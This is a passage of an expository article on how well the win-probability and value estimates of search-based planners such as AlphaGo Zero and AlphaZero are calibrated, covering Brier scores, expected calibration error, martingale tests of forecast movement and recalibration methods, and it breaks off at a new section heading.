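# Calibration of value and win-probability estimates in search-based planning systems

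## What a planner's win probability means

A search-based planning system chooses an action by simulating how each option might unfold and comparing the results. Chess and Go engines are the best-known examples, and defence researchers have looked at using the same methods in wargames. Many of these systems also estimate the probability that the chosen option will succeed. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the options it gives a 70% chance succeed.

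When a planner recommends a plan and reports an 82% chance of success, that estimate is right if about 82 in 100 of the plans it rates at about 82% succeed under specified conditions. A single outcome cannot show whether the estimate was right, because a plan with a true 82% chance still fails almost one time in five. Most of the difficulty lies in specifying the conditions, because the success rate depends on who carries out the plan and who opposes it.

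### Where the number comes from

One source is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that explores possible continuations selectively and averages the evaluations it finds. The tree has the current position at its root, and each branch is a move. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, break the method into four phases, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

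1. Selection. The program walks down the part of the tree it has already built. At each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of that move so far, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the position and to the move, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is large for moves the program has rarely tried, so neglected moves get another look.
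2. Expansion. At the edge of the tree the program adds a new position.
3. Evaluation. The program estimates who will win from there. In the classic method it runs a rollout, one simulated continuation played to the end with random moves.
4. Backup. The program carries the result back to the root and updates the average of every move on the path. If $W$ is the sum of the evaluations that have passed through a move and $N$ the number of visits, then $Q = W/N$.

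If a move has four visits with evaluations of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.83, then $W = 3.28$, $N = 4$ and $Q = 0.82$, and the program reports 82%. A real search makes many more visits but uses the same arithmetic. The figure is an average over the positions the search selected, and how meaningful it is depends on their evaluations.

Random rollouts evaluate positions poorly. In *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), a discussion Spight started among Go players about what their engines' percentages mean, the contributor dfan pointed out that weak rollouts pull the win rate towards 50%, because the side that is ahead may accidentally lose.

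Newer programs evaluate positions with a value function, which is learned and returns the expected result from a given position. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses no rollouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained its neural network on 4.9 million games that the program played against itself over about three days, with 1,600 simulations behind every move. Each stored position carried the final result of its game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training moved the network's output $v$ towards that result. As dfan explained in the forum thread, if a position wins two games in three, its estimate is pulled up two times in three and down the third time, so the estimated win probability settles near two thirds. In practice, though, the network seldom sees the same position twice, so it relies on similarities between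 positions. Its output runs from −1 to 1, and the win probability is $(v+1)/2$, so a reported 82% corresponds to $v = 0.64$.

A value is harder to read as a win probability when games can be drawn. AlphaZero, the successor program that also plays chess, scores a draw as 0, so *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its value as an expected outcome rather than a probability of winning. An output of 0.64 might mean 82% wins and 18% losses, or 64% wins, 36% draws and no losses. Both convert to the same "82%", but the difference matters to anyone who needs a win. The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) predicts win, draw and loss separately, and its search combines them into one expected value only when necessary.

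A win-probability model is a statistical model that estimates, without any search, a team's chance of winning from the current state of a match, such as the score and the time left. An analyst records the state at many moments in past matches and fits a curve to the share of teams that went on to win. The estimate is therefore an average over the teams in the data.

Elo ratings also give win probabilities, but they are fitted to the past results of named players instead of the state of play. In the AlphaGo Zero work, Silver and colleagues rated the final program at 5,185 and its predecessor AlphaGo Master at 4,858. By the standard Elo formula, $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ for a gap of $d$ points, this gap of 327 implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of games between the two. It won 89 of 100 in a separate match. The 87% is clearly a forecast of AlphaGo Zero's share of wins against AlphaGo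 Master, though the match is only a loose check on it because it allowed far more thinking time than the games behind the ratings.

### Three quantities under one name

$P(\text{win} \mid s, \pi, \sigma)$ is the chance that our side wins from position $s$ when it follows policy $\pi$ and the opponent follows policy $\sigma$. People use "win probability" for at least three versions of this quantity, which differ in the choice of $\pi$ and $\sigma$.

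The game-theoretic result is the outcome when both sides play perfectly. Chess and Go have no randomness, so perfect play from any position leads to a fixed outcome, and the chance of a win is either 0% or 100%. Researchers can compute this result only for small games. For instance, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a paper on learned value functions, compares its estimates with exact values in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, but has no exact values for Othello or even 9×9 Go.

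The self-play probability is the program's chance of winning against itself. AlphaGo Zero is trained to estimate this probability, and its search makes the same assumption about the opponent. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that MCTS looks ahead with the same model for the program and its opponent. Spight was not persuaded that engine win rates refer even to this. In his view, a stated 60% did not mean that White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games under any known conditions. When dfan replied that AlphaGo Zero's figure is supposed to be the share of games it would win against itself, Spight called that a plausible theory that still needed testing. He seems right to want a test, because the training target defines what the number should mean, but only played games can show whether the network's estimates are accurate.

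A program's average score against itself from a given position depends on how long it searches and how much randomness the experimenters put into its choice of moves. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) measured White's average score from the opening position of chess, counting a draw as half a point. White scored 54.1% in self-play at the end of training, 51.8% over 10,000 games at one second per move, and 50.8% over 1,000 games at one minute per move. Many players believe that perfect play leads to a draw, which would make the score 50%.

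The third quantity is the chance of winning against a particular opponent, which can be higher or lower than the self-play figure. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo Tree Search* observe that planning against a perfect adversary tends to be pessimistic, because the actual opponent won't always find the most damaging reply. Self-play can also produce estimates that are too high. When Silver and colleagues computed Elo ratings for the AlphaGo programs, they included the matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because self-play bias would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high.

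All three differ in this made-up Go position. Black and White have large groups in a capturing race, where each side tries to capture the other's stones first. Black is to move and can win the race, but only with a long sequence of exact moves.

| Who plays on | Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Perfect players on both sides | 100% |
| The program on both sides | 80% |
| The program as Black, a specialist in such fights as White | 55% |

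Black always wins from this position with perfect play. When the program plays both sides, Black makes a losing mistake in a fifth of games and wins the other 80%. Against the specialist, which poses harder problems, the program wins only 55% of games as Black. An estimate of 80% is therefore correct for self-play but 25 percentage points too high for games against the specialist. Whether the program's estimates are calibrated depends on who plays the rest of the game.

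The example also shows that in a game without chance, probability comes from the players' mistakes or from the limits of the program's search. The forum contributor dfan distinguished a 50% that reflects how early it is in the game from one that arises because a capturing race will decide the game and the program can't search it to the end. In the second case, a longer search might turn 50% into nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

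### Calibration, overconfidence and sharpness

With the players fixed, a planner is calibrated if, for every probability $p$ it assigns, the plans assigned $p$ succeed with frequency $p$. It is overconfident if its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. This is the case if 80% of the plans it rates at 95% succeed, or 80% of those it rates at 5%.

Calibration alone is cheap. If 60% of all plans succeed, a planner that answers "60%" to every question is perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. What it lacks is sharpness, the distance of the forecasts from the base rate. Compare a planner that rates half its plans at 90% and half at 30%, and turns out to be right about both groups. Its overall success rate is the same 60%, but its forecasts separate good plans from bad ones. (Scoring rules, which come up in the next section, reward the two properties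 together.)

A planner can also meet this definition while making large errors that cancel out. Suppose it rates 1,000 positions at 80%. In 900 of them, which are familiar, our side wins 750, or about 83%. The other 100 are out of distribution, meaning they are of a kind that was rare or absent in the estimator's training data, and our side wins 50. Our side wins 800 of the 1,000 overall, so the planner looks perfectly calibrated at 80%, but it is overconfident by 30 points in the out-of-distribution positions. An opponent who can choose which positions arise has a strong incentive to steer the game toward those.

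One way to test a win rate is to see whether it changes with a longer search. Spight did this with Leela Elf, a Go engine, on 137 positions from one human game, comparing its win rates at two settings, one with roughly twice the search of the other. In 11 positions, the win rates differed by three percentage points or more. After he subtracted the median difference, the sign of the difference flipped 50 times from one move to the next, compared with about 68 flips expected by chance. This suggests that a shorter search that overrates Black at one move tends to overrate Black at the next, so the 137 positions amount to far fewer than 137 independent tests. The comparison also can't detect an error that both searches share, and Spight conceded that such estimates can be precise and still wrong.

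### Why strong play does not require accurate probabilities

A program can beat everyone and still have inaccurate probabilities, because choosing a move requires only the right ordering of the options. Suppose two moves would win 60% and 55% of games, and the program rates them 90% and 85%. It picks the better move while overestimating both by 30 percentage points. Another contributor to Spight's thread, moha, argued that the ordering of an engine's win rates should be fairly good even where the percentages are inaccurate, since the engine's strength depends directly on the ordering.

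The size of the estimates matters inside the search, because the selection formula adds $Q$ to an exploration term, and scaling up all the values would change how the search distributes its visits. In match play, AlphaZero picks the move with the most visits, which need not be the one with the highest $Q$. But neither fact means that the reported percentage must match how often the program wins.

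The published AlphaGo Zero figures fit this picture, though they are weak evidence for it. Silver and colleagues tested how well their networks predicted the results of professional human games, using a mean squared error on which a constant answer of 50% would score 0.25. The network trained for three days scored 0.177. The larger network, trained for 40 days, scored 0.180, so it predicted human games no better, even though its search beat AlphaGo Master. Squared error depends on both calibration and sharpness, and some error is unavoidable because professionals sometimes lose from winning positions.

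In the same table, a network trained on human games did worse than either, at 0.207, which favours self-play values. (According to the article's main text, training on human games gave better predictions of professional results, but the table does not support this.) Self-play estimates can evidently carry some information about other players, even when nobody has shown that they are calibrated for those players.

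The one decision for which AlphaGo Zero needed an accurate win probability was when to resign. It resigns when its estimate drops below a threshold, so the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate. To set the threshold, the developers turned off resignation in 10% of self-play games, played those games to the end, and chose a value at which fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game the program could have won. This tested the estimates against outcomes, but only at the low end of the scale and only in self-play. Deciding whether to launch an operation also requires an accurate probability, because the better of two plans may still not be good enough to carry out.

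### From games to military plans

AlphaGo Zero searches using the exact rules of Go, so the positions it considers could occur in a real game. A military planner relies on a simulator instead. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020), in *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, stress that methods such as MCTS depend on a fast simulator that the program can copy and run forward. They also list differences between wargames and Go, including hidden enemy units and random combat results. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) adds that real scenarios have more possible starting states than competitive games and less predictable outcomes. The probability of success that a planner reports therefore depends on a simulated world as well as a simulated opponent, and either may differ from the real one. It also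 depends on how success is defined. Many wargames score outcomes in victory points, so an 82% chance of success may mean an 82% chance of passing a points total set in advance. Goodman and colleagues warn that badly chosen weights for these points can produce implausible behaviour.

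## How calibration is measured

To check a planner's probabilities, an analyst compares its forecasts with how often the plans succeeded. Suppose a planner gave 50 plans a 0.9 chance of success, and 35 of them succeeded. It gave another 50 a 0.3 chance, and 15 succeeded. Its 0.3 forecasts are well calibrated, because 30% of those plans succeeded, but its 0.9 forecasts are overconfident, because only 70% of those plans succeeded.

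A reliability diagram plots such results with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed success rate on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. This planner has one point on the diagonal, at (0.3, 0.3), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7). In general, overconfidence puts points below the diagonal on the right of the diagram and above it on the left. Each point needs an error bar, since chance can move the success rate of 50 plans by several percentage points. For 35 successes in 50, a 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall from the stated 90%.

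### Scoring the forecasts

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, with an average stated probability $p_k$ and an observed success rate $o_k$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|o_k - p_k|.$$

In the example, this is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$, so the planner's probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

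ECE alone is a poor target because a planner can score well by always outputting the base rate. Half of the 100 plans succeeded, so a constant estimate of 0.5 would have an ECE of zero here, and close to zero on later plans if the base rate held. This planner would have a lower ECE than the overconfident one, even though its estimates don't help tell which plans will succeed.

The Brier score puts the two planners in the right order. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure:

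$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Each forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences if the outcome is a success and 0.81 if it is a failure. Each forecast of 0.3 adds 0.49 for a success and 0.09 for a failure. The sum for the 100 forecasts is 23, which gives a Brier score of 0.23. Forecasting 0.5 every time would give a score of 0.25.

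When all the forecasts in a group are equal, the score splits exactly into three parts, where $\bar{o}$ is the overall success rate:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the mean squared distance from the diagonal, $0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.02$. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate good plans from bad ones. The two groups succeeded 70% and 30% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 50%, so resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on how often plans succeed, and is 0.25. The Brier score is therefore $0.02 - 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.23$. The constant forecast has perfect reliability (0) and no resolution, so its score is 0.25.

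Splitting a Brier score into its three parts shows how much of the error came from miscalibration. Silver and colleagues published only the total squared errors, which are Brier scores, for AlphaGo Zero's predictions of professional games, so readers cannot separate out the miscalibration.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If a plan's true chance of success is 0.7 and the planner states $q$, its expected Brier score is $0.21 + (q - 0.7)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Mean absolute error isn't proper. Its expected value for the same plan is $0.7 - 0.4q$, so the planner would do best by stating $q = 1$.

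Log loss, another proper score, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the planner gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. When a plan fails, the log loss is 2.3 if the planner gave it a 0.9 probability of success, 4.6 if the probability was 0.99, and infinite if it was 1. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1. The next table gives scores for four planners on the same 100 plans.

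| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (the example) | 0.10 | 0.230 | 0.688 |
| 0.99 and 0.3 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The planner in the example barely beats the constant forecast on log loss. Raising its 0.9 forecasts to 0.99 makes them sharper but makes the planner worse than the constant forecast on both proper scores. Reports of ECE should therefore include a proper score, or at least a measure of sharpness. A proper score is safer because sharpness also rises with overconfidence.

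### Why ECE is hard to estimate

Real planners seldom state exactly the same probability twice, so the analyst has to group nearby forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its success rate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a benchmark of language models as forecasters, uses ten bins. The measured error can depend heavily on where the bins fall. Suppose a planner rates 50 plans at 0.82, of which 47 succeed, and 50 at 0.88, of which 38 succeed. Each group is off by 12 points. A single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average forecast of 0.85 and a success rate of 85%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 raises the ECE to 0.12. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of such opposite errors within a bin. They need not be rare, since a bin's edges don't show where a planner's errors change sign.

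Small samples, by contrast, tend to make the binned estimate too high, as *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) notes, because ECE takes absolute values and chance deviations in different bins can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated planner that makes ten forecasts at each of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 has an expected ECE of about 0.10, the same as that of the overconfident planner in the example. With 1,000 forecasts at each level, it would be about 0.01. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its sample size and bins. There are corrections for this bias, but they also need enough data in every bin. *h-calibration* (2025) omits the correction for bins of equal width because bins with too few cases can make it unstable.

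More data doesn't solve the problem in general. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a lower bound on the error in estimating squared ECE, which averages squared gaps and equals 0.02 in the worked example. If a planner's forecasts can take any value in some interval around $c$, every estimator has a worst-case average error of at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125. In the bad cases, which are unusual, the planner's error jumps wildly between almost identical forecasts. Ruling them out requires an assumption about smoothness, which binning makes implicitly.

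Chatterjee and Barber's replacement, rankECE, uses no bins. It sorts the forecasts by stated probability and multiplies each forecast's error, $y - p$, by the error of its neighbour in the list. If the planner is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. If it is overconfident around 0.9, both errors tend to be negative there, so their products tend to be positive. In the worked example, the average product would be about $0.2^2 = 0.04$ among the forecasts of 0.9 and zero among those of 0.3, so the overall average recovers the 0.02. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared ECE and, with four or more forecasts, is zero only for a perfectly calibrated planner.

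Their guarantee for a finite sample is loose, though. By their formula, it takes about 23,000 independent forecasts to be 95% sure that the estimate lies within 0.02 of its expected value, and 0.02 is the whole of the miscalibration in the example. (This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors should be smaller.)

Berta and colleagues base V-ECE on the fact that, for any proper score, the calibration error equals the improvement from the best possible relabelling of the forecasts. In the table above, changing 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.21, and the difference is the reliability term. V-ECE learns a relabelling from part of the data and measures how much it improves the score on the rest. It uses modified scores so that the result is in the units of ordinary ECE, and it can separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In a benchmark with known calibration errors, which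 the developers built from real classifiers, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-outcome forecasts.

V-ECE and rankECE both underestimate calibration error on average, whereas binned ECE usually overestimates it in small samples. A clearly positive V-ECE or rankECE is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a value near zero is weaker evidence of calibration because the learned relabelling may have missed the pattern of miscalibration.

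### One result per game

All of these estimators are easiest to justify when results are independent, but forecasts made during the same game share one result. *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike* (Xenopoulos, Doraiswamy and Silva, 2020) modelled win probability in professional matches of a team shooting game and, as is normal for such datasets, labelled every game state in a round with that round's result. An analyst who takes 200 positions from each of 100 games has 20,000 forecasts but only 100 results. If the program misjudges one game, it may be wrong in the same direction 200 times. Error bars that treat the positions as independent could be up to 14 times too narrow ($\sqrt{200} \approx 14$), and simulations with known win probabilities can measure how much too narrow they actually are.

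One way to estimate the uncertainty in an ECE or Brier score is to resample whole games. With 100 games, for example, the analyst draws 100 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every position from each game drawn. They recompute the score, repeat the draw thousands of times, and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. Another approach reduces each game to one quantity before any averaging. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) treats a game's forecasts as a single curve and builds its test from a sum over games.

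Even whole games may not be independent, because the same teams keep playing. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) studied the win probabilities that ESPN published for American football and basketball from 2018 to 2024. Their basketball data contain 3.9 million updates from only 8,276 games. They resampled the teams within each season and weighted each game by the number of times its two teams were drawn. For a conventional calibration check, they also used each game's forecasts at 20 fixed times on the game clock, so that games with more updates didn't count for more. The same concerns apply to a program that plays many games against a few opponents or from a few openings.

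### Forecasts that move too much

A sequence of forecasts contains information that a reliability diagram ignores. If a program says 80% now and can expect to say 70% after the next few moves, it should say 70% already. Ideal forecasts therefore form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value equals the present one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{everything known at time } t\,] = p_t.$$

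In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this property into a test. They define movement as the sum of squared changes, $\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2$, and uncertainty at time $t$ as $p_t(1-p_t)$. For a single step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals $(2p_t - 1)(p_t - p_{t+1})$. The first factor is known at time $t$ and the second has an expected value of zero, so the difference averages zero. Uncertainty is zero at the end of a game, so expected movement over a complete game must equal the starting uncertainty, $p_0(1-p_0)$.

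If a program's win probabilities are accurate throughout a game and start at 80%, the squared changes in its forecast add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on average, regardless of how the game unfolds. Suppose a single move decides the game. The forecast rises to 100% with probability 0.8, a squared change of 0.04, or falls to 0% with probability 0.2, a squared change of 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Now suppose the program has a 60% chance of winning at once and otherwise drops to an even position, which a later move decides. The average is again $0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.16$.

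If a program's forecasts keep swinging without getting closer to a result, their movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty. To test for this, the analyst subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement in each game and checks whether the average difference is zero. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also examines how the difference varies with the time left, which could help show when in a game a program overreacts.

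A single game or operation rarely provides enough evidence to show that a planner's forecasts are miscalibrated. Augenblick and Rabin derive a bound under which a forecast that starts at 80% would have to swing by 20 points about 55 times before an analyst could reject it at the 5% level. They advise against using the test on averages unless total movement in the data is at least 3, which takes about a dozen games that start at 50%.

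Augenblick and Rabin's results show that forecasts can fail their test and still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. The baseball site FanGraphs estimates win probability from what happened in similar past situations. In 11,753 games, its forecasts moved about 7% less than they should have, a small but statistically significant difference. Augenblick and Rabin still describe the algorithm as well calibrated, because a calibration check compares each forecast with the final result, not with earlier forecasts. They suggest that FanGraphs may drop information it has already used, for instance by basing its estimate on the current score but not on how the score came about. Volunteers who forecast geopolitical events moved their probabilities 20% too much.

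The test also misses some errors. A step that starts from exactly 50% contributes nothing, because $2p_t - 1$ is zero. In simulations where the forecaster started at 60% instead of the correct 50% and updated properly afterwards, the test flagged miscalibration in only 6% of trials with 100 sequences each, barely above its false-alarm rate of 5%. So the test can only supplement a reliability diagram.

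Noise in the search also adds movement. If each reported value carries an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$, expected movement rises by $2\sigma^2$ per step, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows in applying the test to AI agents. Over 200 moves, a search error of two percentage points adds $200 \times 2 \times 0.02^2 = 0.16$, which doubles the expected movement of a game that starts at 80%. An analyst who finds excess movement in a planner should therefore repeat the test with longer searches before attributing the excess to the value function. Augenblick and Rabin would still count very large random errors as a fault in the forecasts, which seems right for someone who acts on each update. If the movement is wrong, the filter in Foster and Stine's *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) corrects it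 afterwards and guarantees a smaller mean squared error.

The martingale property also gives a fair standard for collapses. People often remember a forecast by the highest win probability that the eventual loser reached. For a team that starts at $p_0$, the chance of ever reaching $x$ is $p_0/x$, if the forecasts move smoothly. A fraction $1-x$ of the teams that get there go on to lose. Adding up both teams gives

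$$P(\text{loser's peak} \ge x) = \frac{1-x}{x}$$

for any $x$ at or above the favourite's starting probability. Under perfect forecasts, then, the loser will have stood at 90% or higher in about 11% of games. Reports usually publish forecasts only at intervals, which can only lower this figure.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner scored each game in their data against this standard. In basketball, 6.3% of games had collapses so severe that they should occur in at most 5% of games, an excess of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). Teams whose forecast win probability reached 95% or more lost 6.5% of the time, while the forecasts when they first reached that level implied 4.2%. In football, the excess was −0.5 points, well within chance. The basketball result matters because earlier work had found the same broadcaster's forecasts broadly calibrated from one update to the next.

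### Errors that averages hide

Large errors can go unnoticed because they cancel out, as in the earlier example of positions rated at 80%, or because they affect few positions. Suppose a planner rates 1,000 positions at 90%. In 980 of them our side wins 90% of the time, and in the other 20 it wins only 50%. The expected number of wins is $882 + 10 = 892$, so an error of 40 points on 2% of the positions lowers the group's expected success rate by 0.8 points, from 90% to 89.2%. The standard error of a success rate near 90% in 1,000 independent games is 0.95 points, so a drop of this size would not look unusual. It would take about 5,600 games for the drop to equal two standard errors.

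When the same 20 positions are analyzed as a separate group, the problem is clear. If the true chance of winning were 90%, our side would win 10 or fewer of the 20 less than once in 100,000 trials. The data were sufficient to detect the problem, but only if the analyst knew which positions to group together.

Calibration within subgroups makes this a requirement. For every group $G$ on a list that the analyst draws up, positions in $G$ that the planner rates at $p$ should succeed with frequency $p$:

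$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{stated probability} = p,\ \text{position in } G) = p.$$

Calibration can be measured within groups of cases, such as openings, endgames, night operations, or Go positions where two large groups of stones are in a capturing race. Multicalibration, a stronger standard from machine learning, requires approximate calibration within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. Cases can also be grouped by time. In Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's fixed-clock check, the clear gaps between forecasts and results clustered late in games and near probabilities of 0 and 1.

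Testing each group separately requires more data, because 20 groups and ten probability bins make 200 cells to fill. A cell at 90% with 100 independent results has a standard error of three points, and testing every cell at the 5% level would flag about ten of them even in a perfectly calibrated planner. The analyst therefore needs wider intervals to account for the number of cells. More fundamentally, the analysis covers only the groups someone thinks to define, so capturing races won't be tested separately unless someone suspects they are a problem.

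### Recalibration

Once an analyst has measured a planner's miscalibration, they can correct for it afterwards with a function that turns stated probabilities into observed frequencies. The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, fits a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $p'$ the corrected one, and the analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise log loss. A value of $a$ below 1 pulls extreme forecasts in. Temperature scaling is the simpler version with $b = 0$. In the worked example the best fit has $a \approx 0.56$ and $b \approx -0.38$, which sends 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.3 where it is. It also sends 0.6 to about 0.46, although the planner has never said 0.6 and nobody knows how such plans would turn out.

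Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the stated probability rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose there are 50 cases each at forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their success rates are 40%, 60% and 50%. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one step at 55%. It can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it also fits noise when there are few cases.

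The methods differ in how much data they need. Estimating one isotonic step near 70% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 independent results at that step, each from a different game. A logistic curve uses all the results to estimate two numbers, so it can be fitted with far fewer if the true relationship has roughly that shape. The analyst has to test either correction on separate games, because a flexible curve will always look well calibrated on the data used to fit it.

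*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) used recalibration to study cheating in chess. The engine Stockfish reports an expected score for each position, but Keren's games were between copies of it set to play at club level, around 1500 Elo. Keren fitted a separate isotonic curve for each move number, mapping the engine's value to the average result of those games. At move 5 the corrected values covered a much narrower range than at move 30, because an early advantage is a poor predictor of who will win between weak players. The isotonic curves had a lower squared error than a neural network restricted to increasing functions, and the corrected values led to substantially better decisions about when a helper should step in. The correction is specific to the players, so a curve fitted to games between 1500-rated opponents shouldn't be expected to hold for grandmasters.

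Recalibration does little to correct errors confined to unfamiliar positions, because both methods use only the stated probability. They would change the estimate for all 1,000 positions rated at 90% to 89.2%, which leaves the 20 unfamiliar positions overrated by 39 points and makes the other 980 estimates slightly less accurate. A separate correction for the unfamiliar positions would help, but it has to be estimated from results in such positions, and 10 wins in 20 gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 72% for their success rate.

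## What learning and search do to a probability, in theory

A planner's stated probability usually comes from a search that combines many outputs of a learned value function. Theory shows when learning and search each preserve calibration, and often the direction of the error when they don't.

### What the training loss rewards

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training games. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used

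$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the final result of a game and $v$ is the network's value for a position in it. The second term trains the network to predict which moves the search will choose, and the third discourages large weights. Only the first term compares the value with results.

Take one position $s$, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$ be the average result from there. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

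$$\mathbb{E}[(z-v)^2 \mid s] = \text{Var}(z \mid s) + (v - m)^2.$$

The network cannot change the first part, so the loss is lowest at $v = m$. In a game without draws, $m = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the chance of winning, and the usual conversion $(v+1)/2$ then gives exactly $p$. The same property makes the Brier score proper.

Cross-entropy, the other common training loss, is the log loss of the previous section. Its expected value for a stated win probability $q$ is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$, which is negative below $p$ and positive above it, so the minimum is at $q = p$. Either loss therefore pushes a network towards calibration wherever it has plenty of data.

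The average $m$ describes the players who produced the games, which for AlphaZero means the program playing itself. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero adds randomness to its moves during training so that it sees a variety of positions. Its play in training is therefore slightly weaker than in matches, and the resulting values describe that weaker player.

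The training data also determine where the loss has any force. If $d(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from position $s$, the value part of the loss is

$$\sum_s d(s)\left[\text{Var}(z \mid s) + (v(s) - m(s))^2\right].$$

A position with $d(s) = 0$ adds nothing to the loss, however wrong its value estimate. A position that makes up one in a million training examples adds at most 0.000004 to the loss through its value error, even if the network is certain of a win in a lost position. The network's output for such positions depends on how it generalises from other positions, and the loss does not constrain it.

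Generalisation can fail in two ways. For a position that occurs once in the training data, the best-fitting output is the game's result, +1 or −1, so a network flexible enough to memorise its games would predict all their results with certainty. A network that can't distinguish two kinds of position instead predicts their average result for both. Its errors on the two kinds cancel out across the training mix, as in the earlier example of positions rated at 80%.

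Search makes the coverage problem worse because it needs values for many positions that neither player would choose to enter. Trudeau and Bowling note that AlphaZero begins every training game from the starting position and randomises its choice of moves only near the start, so it does little exploration deep in the game. Their variant, Go-Exploit, begins many training games from stored mid-game positions. In Go on a 9×9 board, AlphaZero's mean squared value error on positions that came up in its search was 0.244, compared with 0.165 to 0.179 for four versions of Go-Exploit. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1. On positions reached in actual play, the error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and 0.214 to 0.241 for the Go-Exploit versions.

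These results fit the theory, but other factors may have contributed. Go-Exploit's training games were shorter, so it finished about twice as many per training step, and each finished game supplies one independent result to learn from. Trudeau and Bowling also scored each program on its own games, so part of the gap could come from $\text{Var}(z \mid s)$, the unpredictability of those games. Separating that part from error in the value estimates requires a game whose true values are known.

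### Averaging and maximising

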